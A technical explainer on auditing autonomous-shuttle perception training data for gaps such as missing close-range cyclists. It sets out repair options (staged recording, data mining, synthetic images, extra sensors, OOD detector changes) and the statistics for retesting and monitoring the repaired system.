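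Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested the connection on a trajectory planner, the software that decides where a car should drive. They counted the scenes in NuPlan, a planning dataset, that showed each of nine road situations. Roundabout scenes were among the rarest, with 287 from Singapore and 50 from Boston. The scenes are half a second apart, so the Boston ones cover about 25 seconds of driving.

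They then gave each scene a competence score, which rises with the number of similar training scenes and falls with the scene's complexity. When they trained the planner on Singapore and tested it on Boston, the score's correlation with the planner's errors was about −0.1, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in errors. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine situations includes this difference. The result concerns planning, and the score combines coverage with complexity, so the finding can't be applied directly to object detectors. It does show that a count may predict little if it leaves out something important.

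### Coverage in a learned feature space

An auditor can run every image through a neural network and compare the features it computes, instead of listing attributes. Similar images should have similar features. The auditor collects new images from the ODD and measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. New images with no close neighbours may indicate a gap in the training data.

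Measuring how far images lie from the dataset in a feature space can reveal gaps that nobody thought to list. If the dataset has no people carrying large umbrellas, images of them may lie far from the rest, even if the description of the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't mention umbrellas. This method also avoids dividing continuous quantities, such as an object's distance from the vehicle, into arbitrary bands. The auditor still has to look at the outlying images to find out what they have in common.

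The distances can be misleading, though. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) points out that nuScenes, Waymo Open and BDD100K differ in sensors, resolution and colour grading, so a novelty score that compares datasets may reflect differences between the cameras instead of the scenes. Corrupted images can also look novel. In an experiment outside driving, *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) found that when the pool contained many corrupted images, they made up 97% to 99% of the images picked by methods that selected only for coverage. Filtering the pool for quality first removed the problem.

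A more basic weakness arises when the features come from a network trained on the dataset being audited. If that dataset contains almost no people at close range, training does little to teach the network to distinguish a cropped torso from a post. The network may give both similar features, so the torso appears to have plenty of neighbours. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* shows the general problem on bird photographs, where coverage failed because the features didn't capture the differences that mattered.

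Mühlenstädt and Bause's second method is circular because it compares the CARLA and Argoverse datasets using features from a network trained on scenes from both. The network learned to give a scene the same features after small random changes to speeds and distances and the removal of some links. This makes the features less sensitive to small differences in speed and distance, which an auditor might want to find.

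Features from a network trained on other data reduce the circularity, but that network has its own gaps. A developer can test any such measure by creating a known gap. For example, the developer can take every image that shows a person within 10 m out of the training data, retrain the feature network if it learned from those data, and check whether the measure flags the removed images as far from the remaining data. If it doesn't, it probably won't reveal a real gap at close range either.

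## What to do when an audit finds a gap

Suppose an audit of the shuttle's training data finds 500 different cyclists, but only 40 of them within 10 m, where the developers wanted 300. They can collect more close cyclists, or they can change the shuttle so that it depends less on recognising them. Giving the 40 more weight in training, as described earlier, takes almost no effort but adds no new cyclists to the data.

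### Staged recording

The developers could ask volunteers to ride around the shuttle on a test track. At 20 minutes per rider, recording the missing 260 riders would take about 87 hours, plus time for labelling. The images would come from the shuttle's own camera, and the developers could stage situations that would be dangerous in traffic, such as a cyclist cutting across 2 m ahead.

Controlled studies of how much staged recordings improve detection are hard to find. The main argument for staging is that the images are real and show exactly what was missing. The main risk is that the recordings all look alike. If every close cyclist rides past the same crash barrier, the detector may learn to associate the barrier with cyclists. Recording pedestrians and empty track at the same place makes that less likely, and using several sites adds variety. Developers also have to ask volunteers for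 less obvious cases, such as cargo bikes and child seats, because few will bring them unprompted.

### Searching existing recordings

The missing cyclists may already be in recordings that nobody has labelled. Searching for them avoids new driving and finds people in ordinary traffic.

One method uses a vision-language model, which converts both images and text into lists of features. The software processes every image once and stores its features. A developer then types a description, and the software ranks the images by how closely their features match those of the text. The best method that Embacher and colleagues tested on SearchAD compares the text with small patches of each image and ranks the image by its best-matching patch, which helps with small objects.

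Even this method found rare objects poorly, with a mean average precision of 14.3% over the 90 classes. At the average rate, the top 100 results for a class with 100 relevant images would contain about 18 of them. Searching with five example images instead of text reached 8.3% at best. Typical errors were ambulances in a search for medical staff and dirty windscreens in one for fog. Cyclists are more common than these classes and probably easier to find, but a text query is a poor way to specify "within 10 m", so it would make sense to combine the query with lidar distances.

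Another method is to look for objects unlike those already labelled. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) trained a vehicle detector on a tenth of Waymo Open's training recordings and ran it on the rest. A second network estimated how probable each detected object's features were. Human annotators labelled the objects with the least probable features, and software labelled the others.

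The annotators labelled 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining. Vehicles longer than 7 m made up over 30% of the selection, compared with 2.6% of a random selection. Average precision on these vehicles rose from 43.6% with software labels alone to 57.1%, close to the 60.2% achieved when people labelled everything. Selecting the detector's worst errors worked much less well because many of those objects were hard to see. Keeping only uncertain detections within 50 m that had more than 200 laser points worked better.

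This search covers only objects that the detector has found. If the detector misses half of all close cyclists, the new examples will come from the half it already detects, which are the least useful for training. *VLMine* (2024) uses a vision-language model to produce keywords for each camera image and looks for uncommon ones, but "cyclist" is a common keyword, so this method may not pick out the missed cyclists either. For this gap, the developers could search for moments when the lidar recorded something the size of a cyclist within 10 m and the camera detector drew no box.

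### Synthetic images

With a simulator, the developers can place a cyclist at any distance and get exact labels. Most of the work is in building realistic scenes, after which generating more images takes little effort.

Adding synthetic training images gives mixed results in tests on real images. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, then added 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic ones. They tested every version on 517 real images.

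| Synthetic images added | Detectors that improved | Unchanged | Got worse | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 5 | 1 | 7 | −0.4 points |
| 4,200 | 1 | 0 | 12 | −3.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data helps. Their best detector gained 2.5 points with the smaller amount, but the average over all 13 detectors fell slightly. They give one score per detector and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so some of the small changes may be chance. The real test images also came from the same 145 minutes of video as the real training images, which favours training on real data alone. They report no results by distance.

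Synthetic data seems to help most when real examples are scarce or missing. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that synthetic night images greatly improved detection at night, where real images were lacking. On nuScenes, *SynthDrive* (2025) reports a gain of 2.1% overall and 4.0% for motorcycles after adding 20% synthetic data. *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever, 2022) reports that adding synthetic images reduced the number of real images needed much more for people than for cars, which were already common. However, the study trained each model five times and found that most gains in accuracy were too small to be significant. Two of its authors also work for dSPACE, which sells simulation software.

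The choice of simulator greatly affects bicycle detection. In *RealDriveSim* (2025), detectors trained only on synthetic images scored between 0% and 49% on bicycles in real Cityscapes images, depending on which of four synthetic datasets was used.

If all the close cyclists are synthetic and all the distant ones are real, the detector may learn to recognise the rendering instead of the cyclist. An OOD detector trained on the same mix may accept rendered cyclists at close range and still reject real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by also rendering distant cyclists and close-range scenes without cyclists, but they have to test the result on real close cyclists.

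### A narrower ODD or a lower speed

The developers could exclude cyclists from the ODD, for example by running the shuttle only during hours when the town bans cycling. This needs no new data, but it shortens the service and works only if cyclists obey the ban. Excluding cyclists from the ODD would not make a collision any less harmful to someone who rides anyway.

Driving more slowly gives the detector more frames in which to detect an obstacle before the shuttle has to brake. Suppose a cyclist comes out of an alley and stops 9 m ahead. With the braking assumptions used earlier, the shuttle can't stop in time from 30 km/h. From 20 km/h it needs 5.9 m to stop, so the detector has about half a second, or five extra frames at ten frames a second, to detect her. At 10 km/h the detector has about 24 extra frames. However, a 3 km route takes 9 minutes at 20 km/h instead of 6 at 30 km/h.

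Extra frames help less if the detector keeps missing the same person, and driving slowly doesn't prevent every error. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections. With the same rule, the shuttle could stop for a cyclist 3 m ahead, fail to detect her for 0.9 seconds, drop her from tracking and move off towards her.

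### A second sensor

A sensor that detects whether something is in the way could prevent that, because it doesn't need to recognise a cyclist. Ultrasonic sensors are cheap, and Abbaspour and colleagues report a range of up to 4 or 5 m, with 10 m expected from the next generation. From 18 km/h, the shuttle can stop for a stationary obstacle within 5 m. That range isn't enough for a cyclist approaching at 15 km/h, who covers 5 m in 1.2 seconds, so the shuttle would also need lidar or radar.

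The second sensor must not depend on the same training data. A lidar detector trained on the same 40 close cyclists could miss the same people as the camera detector. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) instead uses an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground are occupied. If the object list shows nothing on an occupied patch, the detector may have missed an object. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) also proposes a separate monitor that checks the object list, and reports that it finds missed objects reliably with very few false alarms.

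How the software combines the sensors is just as important. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of close cyclists, independently of the other. The shuttle then fails to stop for 1% of them if either sensor can stop it, and for 19% if both must agree, which is worse than using one sensor alone. But if either sensor can stop the shuttle, it will also brake for pigeons and plastic bags, and standing passengers may fall.

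### Changing or disabling the OOD detector

If the OOD detector wrongly rejects close cyclists, the developers can switch it off for objects within 10 m, as SMIRK's developers did. This change takes almost no work. In an invented example, the object detector finds 98% of close cyclists and mistakes 5% of harmless objects for cyclists. The OOD detector then rejects 60% of the correct detections and 90% of the false ones.

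| Per 1,000 encounters within 10 m | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists for whom the shuttle doesn't brake | 608 | 20 |
| Harmless objects for which it brakes | 5 | 50 |

Switching off this monitor is sensible, but it moves part of the risk from missed cyclists to unnecessary braking. It also doesn't help with the 20 cyclists the object detector misses. The developers now have to show that the object detector makes few enough false detections on its own. They can't assume this, because SMIRK's detector exceeded its limit for false detections without its monitor. The separate threshold for the first 10 m discussed earlier is a compromise, but choosing and testing it requires more examples of close cyclists, which the dataset lacks.

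If a rejection lasts for the whole encounter, as it does in SMIRK, the software must also cancel it when the cyclist comes within 10 m.

### Checking the repair

The developers need a fresh test set of real cyclists within 10 m, none of whom appear in the training data. They should use this set only once, on the final version. With 299 people, as calculated earlier, a system that misses 1% of such cyclists has about a 5% chance of passing without a miss. If the developers tested five such versions on separate sets, the chance that at least one passed would be about 23%. Testing repeatedly on one set would also let them adjust the system to those particular people, so they should compare possible repairs on other data.

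They also have to check that common cases haven't got worse. The best way is to run the old and new versions on the same images. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 110. The difference is small, but the new version might miss 60 people whom the old one found, and find 50 whom the old one missed. A simple test divides the difference between these numbers by the square root of their sum:

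(60 − 50) / √(60 + 50) = 0.95.

A value below about 2 could easily be chance. The developers should still look at the 60 new misses, because they might all be people in wheelchairs. If they also train the OOD detector on the new data, they have to set its threshold again and repeat these tests on its output.

Finally, the developers have to repeat the audit, because new data changes the proportions of everything else. Suppose the original dataset had 10,000 people, 1,000 of them within 10 m, and the developers recorded all 260 new cyclists during the day.

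| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists within 10 m | 40 | 300 |
| Share of all people who are cyclists | 5% | 7.4% |
| Share of people within 10 m who are cyclists | 4% | 24% |
| Close cyclists recorded after dark | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 300 (2.7%) |

The dataset now meets its target of 300, but it still has only eight close cyclists after dark. The ratio of cyclists to other people at close range is also 7.5 times what it was. By the earlier Bayes calculation, this shifts the detector's logits by ln 7.5, or about 2, in favour of "cyclist", so the detector may label more close pedestrians as cyclists. The developers could correct this shift with logit adjustment, but to fill the gap after dark they would have to record more close cyclists at night.

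### Monitoring after release

The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, but the records show false detections much better than missed objects. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers notice false detections more easily, because the car often stops or swerves for something that isn't there. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that when the software misses a cyclist, it has no correct answer to compare with its own.

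| Object detector | OOD detector | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the cyclist | Accepts her | A normal detection |
| Finds the cyclist | Rejects her | A rejection that someone can review |
| Misses the cyclist | Flags the image | An unfamiliar image that someone can review |
| Misses the cyclist | Flags nothing | Nothing unusual |

If the OOD detector examines only the boxes that the object detector draws, as SMIRK's does, the third case can't occur, and every missed cyclist falls into the last case.

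More driving doesn't close the gap by itself. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo uses software to flag poor driving in recordings of more than 100 million miles. Such software can find a late swerve or hard braking, but like the data flywheel described earlier, it may miss a cyclist the car never detected.

Another sensor can catch some of these cases, for example when the lidar records an obstacle where the object list has none. Developers can also run a larger model on the recordings afterwards, without the time limits of a moving car, but that model may have the same gap if it learned from the same data. In the Waymo study, training on labels from such a model worked well for ordinary vehicles but left the large gap on long vehicles. Training on human labels mostly closed that gap.

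People therefore also have to review some of the recordings. If the shuttle comes within 10 m of two cyclists an hour and fails to detect 1% of them, reviewers must check about 300 encounters, or 150 hours of driving, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed cyclist. They can save time by watching mostly the moments when the lidar recorded something nearby, but they should also watch some randomly chosen hours in case the lidar missed the cyclist too.
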